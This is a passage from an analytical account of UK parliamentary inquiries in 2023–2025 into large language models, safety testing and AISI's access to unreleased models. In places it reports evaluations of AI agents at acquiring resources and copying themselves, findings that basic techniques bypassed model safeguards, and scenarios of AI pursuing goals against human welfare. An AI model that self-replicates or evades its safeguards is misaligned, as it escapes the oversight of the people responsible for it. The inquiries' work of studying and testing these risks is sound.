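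Other fabrications are harder to catch. Koshiyama mentioned American lawyers who had used ChatGPT for a court case, in which the judge discovered that it had made up a precedent. An automatic check would have needed a database of every case. He also thought that choosing what to measure was fairly easy, but agreeing on what score was good enough was much harder.

Irene Solaiman spoke for Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models. Nearly all the popular models came with a model card containing some of the developer's own evaluations, but there were no explicit rules on what a card must include. She warned that some harms, such as effects on employment, would become clear only after release. A common test for gender bias gave limited insight because it treated gender as binary and could not show how a model would behave in a particular setting.

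Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai, a small company that builds open-source AI, said the industry had no standard way to evaluate these models. He said some companies trained models to appear safe, but the guard rails broke very quickly once people began using the models. He also warned that expensive compulsory tests would leave the field to the few companies able to pay for them. This concern was reasonable, but it also suited his company's interests.

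Baroness Harding asked whether the arguments for closed models and for open ones were all commercial self-interest. Koshiyama, whose own company tested products for other firms, recalled a large technology company that had wanted a case for its closed products. It decided to argue that it could accept legal liability and hire an outside firm to test the product before customers used it.

### The developers on their own tests

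Microsoft and Meta sent policy executives to the Communications and Digital Committee's hearing on 14 November. Rob Sherman of Meta said the company's experts had tested its open model, Llama 2, for risks to privacy and safety and for help with biological weapons. He said they and outside testers had also red teamed the model, which means attacking it deliberately to find faults, but he did not say what faults they had found.

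Owen Larter of Microsoft acknowledged that more safety work was needed, and asked how developers could evaluate highly capable models well enough to be confident they had found the risks. Microsoft published "transparency notes" telling customers what its products could and could not do. Larter also gave no test results for dangerous capabilities.

The two executives disagreed about regulation. Larter wanted the government to license developers of the most capable future models and require them to show that they had tested each model thoroughly before release. Sherman feared that only large companies could cope with licensing. He preferred to have developers assess their own models against agreed standards and keep records for a regulator to inspect.

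Each company's position suited its own interests. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, which kept its best models closed and had the resources to obtain a licence. Meta gave away its Llama models and benefited when outsiders improved them, as Sherman acknowledged. When Stowell asked whether a company could recall an unsafe model, Sherman said it depended on the technology. He then discussed precautions before release, guidance for users and licence terms, but did not describe any way to recall a model that people had already downloaded.

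A week later the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee expected to question three more developers. Its notice of the session, *Lords committee to quiz OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Aleph Alpha*, listed Sandro Gianella, OpenAI's head of European policy. OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, four days before the hearing, and nobody from the company appeared.

Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, told the Communications and Digital Committee that Med-PaLM 2, a model trained to answer medical questions, could perform at the level of US expert medical qualifications. This capability had been measured, but he gave no score. He accepted that using the model in a product would carry many risks. On the dangers of language models, he described the company's procedures, saying that it had published a list of possible risks in 2021 and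 that both its own staff and outsiders red-teamed its models.

Baroness Fraser asked Ghahramani whether anyone could have enough confidence in a company's testing of its own model before release. He answered that companies always had work to do before and after release. He welcomed AISI as an outside assessor. But his company had an interest in how ministers acted on any assessment, and he favoured leaving much of the regulation to existing bodies in each sector.

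Fraser also asked whether there were credible warning indicators for the next generation of models. Jonas Andrulis, founder of the German developer Aleph Alpha, said researchers had some ideas about what to look for. But he said models had already done things that some of the best researchers had thought impossible, and nobody was completely sure that everything was under control. This admission did not help his case against strict European rules on general-purpose models, which would have applied to his company.

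The committee put the same question to OpenAI in writing. OpenAI's *Written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024), dated 5 December 2023, did not name an indicator. The company said it carried out "rigorous testing" before every release, consulted outside experts and was setting up a team to evaluate dangerous capabilities. It also conceded that the science of measuring risks from frontier models was "still nascent".

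OpenAI had published test results for GPT-4 nine months earlier but included none in this submission. It supported AISI and wanted independent experts to check its safety work, and it also asked for rules that would preserve access to the technology it sold. Early in its final report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee quoted OpenAI's prediction of "immense, tangible benefits to society". In the opening chapter, it cited written evidence from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, among others, in support of a policy that encourages responsible innovation. Neither the prediction nor the policy argument was a test finding.

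### Still no finding from AISI

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, did not sell models, but it had an interest in standards and government research because it helped run the AI Standards Hub and worked with the security services. Florian Ostmann, who led its work on the hub, told the Communications and Digital Committee in October that risk depended on use. A model that writes poetry needs different safeguards from one that recommends medical treatment.

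In September, the institute's incoming chief executive, Jean Innes, had told the committee that researchers had found half of the abusive tweets in one study were aimed at 12 Premier League footballers. The study measured online abuse rather than what a language model could do.

In its final report, the committee wrote that language models make malicious activities easier and may lead to new kinds of risk. It cited answers from Innes and Hogarth, and written evidence from the Turing and the science department. The two answers were expert opinion about what was likely to happen. Innes had warned about disinformation and large-scale cyber-attacks, and Hogarth had predicted rapid growth in computing power.

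The science department was responsible for AISI, so its ministers and officials had a reason to present the new body favourably. On 28 November, at the inquiry's last hearing, Harding asked the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, what AISI had done. Camrose told the Communications and Digital Committee that AISI was about a month old and was recruiting, preparing for the next summit, talking to the United States and Singapore, and supporting an international scientific report on AI safety. He said it was also continuing its evaluations work, but he reported no test findings.

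Sam Cannicott, one of his officials, then said that evaluating frontier models and the harms they might cause "really only sits in the hands of industry". AISI was still building the capacity to reach an independent view.

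## How the Lords report judged catastrophic risk, February to November 2024

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its report on 2 February 2024, nine weeks after an official told it that only industry could really evaluate frontier models. The committee discussed risk in chapter 5 and called for compulsory testing in chapter 7. Its main forecast was that a language model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within three years, although nobody could rule one out.

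### How large a disaster has to be

The committee found that official papers and academic studies used terms such as "catastrophic" inconsistently. It borrowed a scale from the National Risk Register, the government's public list of threats to the country.

| Level | Economic damage | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Millions of pounds | 1–8 | 1–17 |
| Limited | Tens of millions | 9–40 | 18–80 |
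| Moderate | Hundreds of millions | 41–200 | 81–400 |
| Significant | Billions | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 |
| Catastrophic | Tens of billions | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |

The table did not cover existential risk (a global threat to human life), which was a separate category. The committee called its use of the scale approximate. The register covers malicious acts over the next two years and other risks over the next five, while the committee used a three-year period for both.

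The committee's forecast used fixed thresholds, which make it easier to check, but the wording was inconsistent. In the body of the chapter, a catastrophe might involve more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties "and/or" losses above £10 billion. In the conclusion and executive summary, the forecast combines deaths and financial losses. A cyber-attack that cost £20 billion and killed nobody would therefore be a catastrophe under the first wording but not the second. Such an attack is probably easier to carry out than one that also kills thousands of people, so the forecast is more likely to prove correct under the second wording.

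### Near-term harms

The committee expected language models to act at first as a "force multiplier" for people who already meant harm. It thought the effects over three years would be minor to moderate, which on its scale meant at most 200 deaths or costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. It based this on three witnesses from its September hearing, written evidence from regulators and others, and a government paper on the risks of generative AI to 2025.

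The committee did not expect safeguards to help much. It cited Lyric Jain's figure that they stopped only 15 per cent of disinformation prompts, and a *New Scientist* article about GPT-4 giving advice on planning terrorist attacks when asked in Zulu. The Zulu example shows that the safeguard could fail, but not how often it did.

The committee then examined four kinds of harm:

- **Cyber-attacks.** The security company Check Point had reported criminals starting to use ChatGPT. To show what even a modest improvement in attacks might cost, the committee pointed to the WannaCry attack of 2017, which affected 30 per cent of NHS trusts and cost £92 million. That would count as "limited" on its scale.
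- **Terrorism.** Europol, the EU's police agency, had found the models useful for terrorism and propaganda. After someone leaked Meta's LLaMA model on the website 4chan, users reportedly turned it into hate-speech chatbots within two weeks. For comparison, terrorism killed 93 people in England and Wales between April 2003 and March 2021.
- **Child sexual abuse images.** Researchers at Stanford had predicted that realistic fakes would become much easier to make within a year. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks such material, said this was already happening.
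- **Disinformation.** Jain estimated that Russia's campaign during the 2016 US election had cost at least $10 million, and that a private individual could now generate comparable material for $1,000.

Much of this evidence came from reported incidents or from organisations that track the harm, which makes it some of the strongest in the chapter. But the scale is based on deaths and financial cost, which suits only the first two harms. It does not measure the damage done by abuse images, or by a long dispute over whether an election result was valid, which was the committee's worst case for disinformation, so the "minor to moderate" rating means little for these two harms.

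### Three routes to a catastrophe

The first route was the release of a biological or chemical agent. The committee cited a June 2023 paper by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues as evidence that models could already identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, explain how to engineer them and suggest suppliers unlikely to raise an alert. The paper described a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots gave them this kind of information, but there was no comparison group using only a search engine, so the exercise could not show how much the chatbots had added. The committee noted that an attacker would still need expertise, materials and probably a sophisticated laboratory.

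The second route was a destructive cyber tool. The committee imagined AI agents that could navigate the internet with little supervision, break into systems, use payment services and improve themselves as they worked. It could draw on an evaluation by researchers at the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that had tested GPT-4 before its release. They had given four simple agents twelve tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to obstacles, and the agents completed only the easiest.

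The committee reasonably took this as a sign that such tools did not yet exist. But the researchers had warned that their tests gave little assurance about the next generation of models, and a three-year forecast depends mostly on later generations. The committee suggested that new models might be capable of much more advanced attacks, citing a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, about a rumoured breakthrough at OpenAI.

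The third route was the failure of critical infrastructure. Operators might connect a model to the electricity grid or a military planning system, for example. If the model failed suddenly, engineers might struggle to fix it because they could not see how it worked. The committee cited no test or incident for this scenario, which depends as much on what operators choose to connect as on what models can do.

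The three-year forecast came from expert opinion. The committee wrote that most of its evidence suggested these events were less likely within that time. The footnote lists two answers from the September hearing and written evidence from the Royal Academy of Engineering, Microsoft, Google and Google DeepMind, OpenAI, and the science department. Four of the five submissions came from companies developing the technology or from the department that ran AISI. Those four may well have been right, and Stuart Russell, who was much more worried about AI, largely agreed about the models of 2023. The companies were best placed to support the forecast with test results, but the committee did not cite any from them.

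### Models that nobody can recall

The committee considered open-weight models, which it called "open access" models, separately because they could make any of these dangers harder to contain. It noted that some people could already train one in six hours for a few hundred dollars. That figure came from Koala, a chatbot that Berkeley researchers had made by adapting LLaMA, so it covered the cost of modifying a released model but not the far larger cost of building LLaMA.

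Google DeepMind told the committee that anyone could get round the safeguards of an openly available model, and that the spread of its capabilities was "irreversible". This argument suited the company, which kept its own best models closed, but the LLaMA leak had already shown that such spread could happen. The leak also supported the committee's warning that keeping models closed would not remove the risk, since hackers, spies or unhappy employees might release them.

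The committee found a credible security risk, but thought a ban would be disproportionate and probably ineffective. It asked AISI to find ways to identify and track released models, and to review how far it was safe to publish the code, trained parameters and training data of some types of model.

### From a blind spot to compulsory tests

The committee's argument for compulsory tests runs roughly as follows:

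1. A catastrophe is unlikely within three years, but nobody can rule it out.
2. Nobody has agreed on the signs that would show one approaching.
3. The government could therefore be taken by surprise, and needs to deal with this "intelligence blind spot" at once.
4. Voluntary promises from a few companies would not give ministers the power to act in time, so the most dangerous models need compulsory tests.

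The second step came from Dame Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who told the committee that people understood the warning signs of a pandemic well, but "we do not have that spelled out" for AI catastrophes. Working them out was part of AISI's job. One warning sign might be a model completing an agreed set of hacking tasks without help. McLean is a good source here because she had no obvious reason to exaggerate a gap in her own government's knowledge. OpenAI had also conceded that the science of measuring such risks was at an early stage.

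The committee asked AISI to publish, "as an immediate priority", an assessment of how a catastrophe might happen and what the warning signs would be. It also wanted AISI to suggest how the government could encourage developers to design systems to be safe from the start, as Russell had recommended, instead of adding safeguards later.

The committee based the fourth step on political and legal evidence. The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, who returned within days, had shown that the people making promises to the government could change suddenly. Given 25 years of lawsuits and controversy over technology, the committee doubted that the companies would keep cooperating. The government had no testing agreements with Chinese developers. It was also unclear what ministers could do if a company released a dangerous model against official advice. The AI minister, Viscount Camrose, suggested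 that the company might be breaking some existing rule.

The committee recommended that developers of "high-risk high-impact" models share their test results with the government. It also wanted clear legal powers to enforce safety recommendations, suspend a release, order a recall, or make websites take a model down. The reasons for these measures are persuasive even if the three-year forecast is right, because they concern what ministers could do if it were wrong. As with the safety argument, the summary is blunter than the chapter. The summary says that relying on voluntary commitments "would be naïve", whereas the chapter says only that it would be naïve to expect them to be enough in the long term.

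The tests did not exist yet. McLean had also told the committee that AI had nothing comparable to even the first stage of a medicine trial. The committee acknowledged that deciding which models to cover would be hard. It considered selecting them by size, computing power, cost, general capability or ability in one dangerous area, and thought a combination that changed over time might work best. Adriano Koshiyama, the auditor, had warned that agreeing on a pass mark would be difficult too. The committee left these questions for AISI to work out with companies, regulators and civil society.

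A compulsory test with no pass mark would still give ministers results that companies could otherwise keep to themselves, and AISI could use those results to learn what a warning indicator should be. But it would be hard to justify suspending a release if nobody had agreed how to interpret the test. Take-down orders would also do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people had already copied.

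### Were existential fears "exaggerated"?

In the executive summary, the committee called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and said they must not distract policymakers. In the chapter, which does not use that word, the committee described scenarios in which people gradually handed control to systems they did not understand, or systems pursued goals that conflicted with human welfare. It considered an existential disaster almost certain not to happen within three years and highly likely not to happen within ten. It hoped concern would fade as understanding grew, but said the government still had a duty to monitor every possibility.

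The evidence was again mostly opinion, including the answers that Phil Blunsom and Russell had given in September. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute wrote that existing capabilities were "meaningfully different" from those an existential threat would require. The committee also mentioned surveys in which people in the industry gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2035.

There is a good case for the committee's view. Anything that threatened all human life would also kill more than 1,000 people in Britain, so an existential disaster cannot be more likely than a catastrophe. The committee could therefore consistently be unsure whether a model might help someone kill thousands and fairly confident that it would not end humanity. The systems of 2023 also seemed to lack abilities that an existential disaster would require. Russell had pointed to long-term planning as one such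 ability, and the Alignment Research Center's agents had failed at much simpler tasks. People were already using AI to make images of child abuse, and ministers have limited time. Some of the companies warning about extinction might also have benefited from rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

But these points support a short-term forecast better than they support the word "exaggerated". Calling a fear exaggerated requires some idea of how large it should be. Russell had said only that he could not be certain the missing abilities would take more than 20 years to develop. He could be right even if nothing terrible happened within ten years. The committee did not show that his concern was excessive, or name anyone whose concern was.

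The lack of warning indicators is a further problem. Suppose experts begin by thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that a dangerous capability is close. If they have indicators that would detect it 80 per cent of the time and never give a false alarm, and the indicators show nothing, the chance falls to about 2 per cent:

0.10 × 0.20 / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 0.02

Without indicators, people will see no warning whether the danger is close or not, so the chance stays at 10 per cent. The committee could still rely on expert judgement and on what existing models failed to do. But the absence of warnings could give it little reassurance, because it had found that nobody knew what a warning would look like. Elsewhere in the report, it also said there was a "realistic possibility" of unexpected leaps in capability.

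The committee also left unclear how likely it thought an existential disaster was. In a single sentence, and without giving numbers, it called the risk a "remote chance" and said it was "highly likely" that no such disaster would happen within a decade. British intelligence analysts use a published scale on which a "remote chance" is up to about 5 per cent and "highly likely" is about 80 to 90 per cent. If the committee was using that scale, it was calling the risk remote while allowing a 10 to 20 per cent chance of disaster within a decade, though it probably did not mean that.

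The evidence available in early 2024 supported the three-year forecast for existential risk quite well and the ten-year forecast less well, but it did not support the word "exaggerated" in the summary. The chapter's conclusion was closer to the evidence, but a busy minister was more likely to read the summary. The committee's public web feature, UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion about the future*, simplified the judgement further with the line "A robot apocalypse is not likely."

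### Too narrow an idea of safety

The committee also used a timeline to argue that the government had "pivoted" too far towards high-stakes AI safety. In April 2023 ministers had announced £100 million for a taskforce to build up Britain's AI capabilities and encourage businesses to adopt safe models. By September they had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and emphasised its role in evaluating risk. When the taskforce became AISI, its work on public sector use and UK capabilities passed to other teams in the department. Meanwhile, the government had disbanded two advisory groups with wider interests, the AI Council and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

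Dame Wendy Hall, who had not taken a side in the companies' dispute over open models, told peers that the government had gone into "the tunnel of safety and security risks". McLean replied that the work remained balanced even though public rhetoric had changed. Camrose partly agreed with the critics, saying in UK Parliament's transcript of the evidence that much of the government's talk had necessarily been about safety, and that he wished it could give innovation equal emphasis.

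The timeline is good evidence that ministers had changed what they talked about and which advisers they kept. But the government's spending suggests different priorities. During 2023 it had announced £1.4 billion for computing facilities, compared with about £400 million for AISI up to the end of the decade. The committee also recommended much more work for AISI, which it wanted to develop indicators, tests and ways of tracking models, and to study harms such as discrimination. Its main complaints were that safety had become too narrow, and that Britain would struggle to lead on it without a strong AI industry to train and keep experts.

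The committee was also worried about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they start to serve its interests. This can happen without corruption if officials who lack technical knowledge rely on a few companies for advice, or if a small group of experts come to think alike. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning professor at Cambridge, saw "a very serious danger" of capture. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, warned against letting large companies use speculative claims about risk to form a "government-protected cartel". The firm invested in AI start-ups, so it had its own reasons to oppose strict rules.

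The danger was particularly relevant to AISI because it needed to hire people from the leading companies and get access to their models, and the committee now wanted it to help write compulsory tests for them. A test that only the largest companies could afford would protect them from competition, whether or not it improved safety. The committee asked for outside challenge to policy decisions, public consultation on technical standards, and checks on how new rules would affect competition. It had also asked about Ian Hogarth's investments. It found no suggestion that they had influenced policy, but it wanted a public statement within six months of any senior appointment confirming that the person had dealt with conflicts of interest.

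### The government's reply

The science department first told the media that it did not accept the committee's findings. Four days later Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, appeared before the committee on the day her department published its response to the white paper consultation. In the transcript, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024), she rejected the charge that safety had displaced innovation and called them "two sides of the same coin". She said the government was dealing with the risks so that people would trust AI enough to use it. Baroness Stowell, the chair, recalled that parts of the technology industry had talked of a "robot apocalypse" in 2023. Donelan thought media coverage sometimes leaned towards catastrophe because such stories attracted readers.

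The government published its formal response on 2 May. In the covering letter, dated 17 April, Donelan (2024) wrote that she was pleased the committee supported the government's overall approach. Ministers accepted that "highly targeted binding requirements" might be necessary for the developers of the most powerful systems, but said they would not rush to legislate before they fully understood the evidence on risks and possible remedies.

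Ministers wanted better evidence before requiring anything of the companies, while the committee wanted compulsory testing partly because it would produce that evidence. Ministers could fairly reply that AISI was already gathering evidence through voluntary access, and that Parliament might write a poor law if it acted too soon. That answer depended on the companies continuing to cooperate.

The response also reported that AISI had recruited 30 technical experts with a combined 168 years of experience in frontier AI. New members of its research unit had to declare conflicts of interest, which AISI handled under a process agreed by the department's most senior civil servant. The recruitment figures showed that AISI had become more capable since the November hearing, but they described its staff rather than the findings of its tests.

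On the same day, Stowell (2024) wrote back that the response showed more common ground than the department's first comment had suggested. She welcomed the department's work on safety tests for high-risk models, and said the focus on high-stakes safety had been excessive between April 2023 and January 2024. But she was disappointed that the government had not publicly committed to stronger protection against regulatory capture, which she thought required more than declarations of interest. The longest part of her letter was about copyright, and she did not mention warning indicators.

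Donelan (2024) replied on 16 May that the government had brought technical expertise in-house without compromising its impartiality, and that AISI "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". This was a partial answer, because although companies have less reason to target an institute that cannot make rules, it can still influence rules through its choice of tests and of risks to study. Donelan also cited as a strength that many AISI researchers had worked at leading AI companies, which had been one of the committee's concerns.

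### What peers said in November 2024

The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, after Labour had won the general election. Stowell asked for better warning indicators of biological attacks, destructive cyber weapons and infrastructure failure, which she thought especially important as AI systems became able to direct themselves (House of Lords, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). But she also said the greatest danger was missing the opportunities, and asked the minister to promise that any new safety tests would apply only to the largest and riskiest models. She was pleased that the department had published the conflicts of interest of key senior figures.

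Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat who was not on the committee, made the main attack on its treatment of existential risk. He pointed out that the committee had given the subject seven of its report's 259 paragraphs, and objected to its "hope" that concern would decline. He said an assurance about the next three years was not very comforting to those who hoped to live longer than that. When he had asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI who had left Google to warn about its dangers, for some good news, he said, Hinton had replied, "It's a good time to be 76". He also quoted the astronomer Lord Rees, who had compared spending on unlikely disasters to buying fire insurance.

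The insurance comparison answers part of the committee's argument. People insure their homes against unlikely fires because they could not afford the loss. A remote chance of extinction could likewise justify serious spending, and the committee had not weighed the probability against the size of the harm. But the comparison does not show how much to spend, or whether more money for AISI would lower the risk. Strasburger, like the committee, relied on expert opinion.

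Lord Knight, a Labour peer who had joined the committee after it finished the report, agreed that catastrophe was not imminent but wanted regulation because AI could pose a risk of extinction. Lord Griffiths, also Labour, said the committee had disagreed from the beginning. Michael Wooldridge, its specialist adviser, had urged members to concentrate on the technology's positive side, but Griffiths had dissented because the implications worried him. He reminded peers of Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project when he realised Germany was no longer developing an atomic bomb, and asked for more warnings from people inside the AI industry. Griffiths's account does not show that Wooldridge's advice changed the report's conclusions, but there had been no sign of his dissent in the published report.

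The science minister, Lord Vallance, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the House of Lords that the new government would introduce binding requirements for the handful of companies developing the most advanced models and would put AISI on a statutory footing. The law would build on the commitments companies had made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. But in answer to Lord Kamall's question about compulsory safety tests, he said that the voluntary model, which had made large companies want to come to AISI, was "the correct one".

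These answers can be compatible, because a law could require companies to keep their existing promises without setting tests that a model must pass. But Vallance did not explain which duties would become binding, or whether a company could still refuse to let AISI test a model. The committee had objected to voluntary testing mainly because ministers could not compel anyone to take part, so he left peers without a clear answer on whether he accepted that objection.

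Vallance described three researchers' views on existential risk. Yann LeCun of Meta considered the fear "preposterously ridiculous", Hinton thought it was time to confront the danger, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind held a view between the two. Vallance said that a central government team was monitoring AI risks, and that in the long term it would have to consider whether systems might cause harm autonomously.

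That week AISI had published a detailed report on its pre-release testing of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A year earlier, Camrose had been unable to give the committee any findings from AISI. Vallance presented the report as a step towards making such testing public, but he did not name a warning indicator or tell peers what the testers had found, and nobody asked about the findings.

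## The Commons science committee and access to unreleased models, October 2023 to January 2025

Testing a model before its release gives a government time to act on the results. Findings made after release may come too late, especially if the model is open-weight. From November 2023, the Commons science committee tried to find out whether AISI could test models before release, and it received a partial answer in January 2025.

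### What the companies had agreed

On 8 November 2023, six days after the Bletchley Park summit closed, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's outgoing summit representative, and Emran Mian, a director general in the science department. Clifford said that the nine companies' agreement on testing before release covered the next generation of models, which he expected in 2024, and that national security agencies would take part (Q659). The G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea and Australia were also part of the agreement. China was not, because Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets (Q660).

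The Labour MP Dawn Butler asked how firm the agreement was. Clifford said it was not a law and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow" (Q687). He believed they had signed in good faith.

A company could also give the government less access than it wanted without withdrawing entirely. Clifford did not say how to decide whether a model belonged to the "next generation", so a company might argue that an improved version of an existing model did not count. He also did not say how long testers would have with a model before its release.

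In June, before the summit, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised early access to their models. Clifford first described the terms of AISI's access agreements as if they were already in force (Q665), but later said the agreements with these three companies were still being negotiated (Q687). The agreements were complex because they had to protect commercial secrets, intellectual property and security. The government had not asked for the models' trained parameters because it thought it could test for the risks without them.

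Mian gave three reasons for having a public testing body: companies were under pressure to release products quickly, they should not assess their own products, and the science of evaluation was new enough to need public money (Q667). Butler pressed him on whether AISI was ready. He said it was "in many ways" fully up and running (Q670), then said he would not call it fully operational (Q671). AISI's researchers had presented early findings at the summit, although much of that work had not been peer reviewed.

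Clifford described one of those findings (Q688). When researchers changed cues about a user's social class, a model gave less ambitious advice to someone who seemed working class. He did not name the model or say how many times the researchers had run the test. The test concerned bias rather than an extreme risk, but it was the only specific AISI result MPs heard that day. Butler asked for the summit presentations, and Mian promised to come back to her (Q689). The committee did not use the finding about social class in its final report, even in the section on bias.

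Mian also suggested that public testing would reassure small businesses that built products on large models, because they would know the public sector had done the safety work and would not need to repeat it for each contract (Q747). This went further than AISI's stated role. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, published the week before, said AISI would test new types of AI to understand what each model could do, but would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for a decision to release one. A small business would therefore still have to judge whether a model was safe enough for its customers.

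The committee's chair, Greg Clark, wrote to the Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan, on 10 November, and she replied on 24 November, according to UK Parliament's list of the inquiry's publications. The committee cited neither letter in the AISI chapter of its final report.

### What Donelan told MPs in December

Donelan appeared before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 13 December with Sarah Munby, her department's most senior civil servant. Donelan said there would be no AI bill in that session of Parliament (Q756). She argued that new models would arrive within six months, while a law usually took about a year, and that the "landmark agreement" on testing allowed the government to act sooner.

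This was a good reason to begin with voluntary testing but a weaker reason to delay a bill, because a process that takes a year needs to start early. Donelan also argued that ministers might stifle innovation if they legislated before they understood the risks (Q757).

Members of the committee disagreed about this. Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative, was pleased that there was no bill, because nobody had told him what it should contain (Q781). Tracey Crouch, also a Conservative, had told Mian in November that she found some of the evidence about AI's potential harms "quite frightening", and that his answers had not given her much confidence (Q726).

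Donelan said Britain had the world's only working institute able to evaluate the next generation of models (Q781). Fifteen days earlier, an official from her department had told peers that only industry could really evaluate frontier models. These statements could both be true if AISI could run some tests but could not yet judge a model's dangers independently. Donelan did not say which tests the institute could run.

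Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour member, asked whether the testing announced at the summit had begun. Donelan said it had, but that AISI had evaluated only some earlier models because the next generation was not ready (Q783). Google had begun releasing its Gemini models a week before, and nobody asked whether they counted as next-generation models. If Donelan was right, the companies had not yet had to keep their promise, so the lack of any reported refusal was little evidence of how well the agreement would work.

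Donelan was confident that it would. When the Labour MP Graham Stringer reported that academics at Harvard feared the companies' leaders had little regard for democracy, she replied that "the proof is in the pudding", because the companies had volunteered for testing and published their safety policies (Q799). Outsiders could check the published policies, but a company's signature was not evidence that it would do what it had agreed to. Clark added that large companies might welcome rules that blocked their competitors (Q803).

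Donelan invited the committee to a private demonstration of AISI's work in the new year (Q782). The committee's final report does not mention a demonstration. Members might have learned a great deal from one, but readers could not have checked what members saw unless AISI also gave the committee something to publish.

Long Bailey had a similar problem when she asked about conflicts of interest. Munby said that Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, would sell his relevant investments at their value on his appointment, so he could not profit from the job (Q784). But Munby did not plan to publish a declaration of interests for AISI's leaders beyond what was usual for civil servants. When Long Bailey said the committee would have to take her word for it, Munby replied that this was how the process usually worked (Q787).

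### What AISI had published by May 2024

In February 2024, AISI published its third progress report. A summary by the technology trade association techUK, *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024), said AISI was now testing models before deployment. AISI chose models partly by how much computing power the developer had used to train them and how widely available they were likely to be. In April it agreed to carry out at least one joint test of an already public model with its new American counterpart.

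AISI published its first detailed results on 20 May, in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI: May update*. It had tested five publicly available models, which it did not name:

- **Chemistry and biology.** Several models answered more than 600 expert-written questions about as well as people with PhD-level training.
- **Cyber-attacks.** Several models completed simple hacking challenges meant for secondary school pupils but struggled with those meant for university students.
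- **Agents.** Two models completed short tasks, such as simple software engineering problems, but could not plan and carry out more complex ones.
- **Safeguards.** Basic techniques could get past the safeguards of all five models, and some gave harmful answers even when the testers had not tried to get round them.

These results were the kind of independent evidence that the committee's inquiry had lacked, but they described the models of early 2024, which later models soon surpassed. They were also clearly limited, because a model that can answer questions about biology can't necessarily help someone make a weapon.

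The committee's final report, published on 28 May as HC 38, mentions that AISI had released results for five models but does not give the results. The committee had little time to use them, because it agreed the report on 23 May, three days after AISI published the results and one day after Rishi Sunak called a general election. It did complain in detail that AISI might not have been able to test some models.

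### The report that companies had withheld models

The complaint arose from events in April. On 17 April, an MP asked Donelan in the Commons which models AISI would test before release, and she did not confirm any. Two days later, the news outlet Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed such testing, of its Gemini model, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet given AISI access to unreleased models.

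Between those two dates, Meta released Llama 3, whose trained parameters anyone could download. Nobody could recall the model after that. Clifford had told the committee that if a company planned to release a whole model openly, governments needed to test the whole model first. If Politico was right, Meta had not given AISI that chance. Whether this broke the Bletchley agreement depended on whether Llama 3 belonged to the next generation of models, which was unclear from the public record.

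The committee said it was concerned by "suggestions" that AISI had been unable to test unreleased models. If true, this would undermine AISI's mission and its ability to increase public trust in the technology. The committee cited only the Politico article as a source for the suggestions, and Computer Weekly also traced the concern to Politico's reporting. The committee cited no reply from the companies or AISI, and no oral evidence later than Donelan's appearance in December.

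The committee was right to write "if true", because a single press report is thin evidence for a finding about four leading AI developers. Donelan's silence made the finding more believable, since her government had presented the agreement as one of the summit's main achievements and she had a strong reason to announce any successful tests. But she may also have stayed silent to protect companies' secrets, or because negotiations were continuing. And a company that has "yet to" give access has not necessarily refused.

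It asked the government to settle the matter by publishing:

- which models AISI had tested before deployment, how it had tested them and a summary of what it had found
- whether developers had changed a model as a result, or had declined to make changes
- which models AISI had been unable to get access to, and why
- the name of any developer that had refused access, and its justification.

With these answers, Parliament could have known whether a company had refused access or only delayed it. It could also have seen whether the tests affected what companies released, which they might not have done even if AISI had excellent access.

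The information would also have helped Parliament judge whether to legislate. In February 2024, the government had set out conditions for considering binding rules on the most capable models, one of which was that it no longer had confidence that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary measures effectively. The committee asked for more detail on these conditions, including any thresholds for model performance or computing power, and asked for quarterly reviews of whether they had been met. A list of refusals would have been direct evidence on the condition about voluntary measures, but only the government and the companies could supply it.

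The committee wanted the next government to "stand ready" to legislate if voluntary commitments and existing regulation proved insufficient, but it did not ask for a legal power to make companies hand over their models. This was more cautious than the Lords committee's call for compulsory tests four months earlier, and more cautious than the committee's own recommendation on bias, which would have required organisations to have AI independently tested before deploying it. A hospital might therefore have needed an outside test before using a model whose developer could still refuse one.

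### Testing outputs instead of explaining models

The "black box" was one of the twelve challenges in the committee's interim report. The committee now recommended accepting that the workings of some models "are and will remain unexplainable". It said regulators should prioritise checking what a model produces, while still trying to learn how it reached its answers. In its press notice, published by Wired-Gov, the committee presented this as a call for "stronger testing" whenever nobody could see a model's chain of reasoning.

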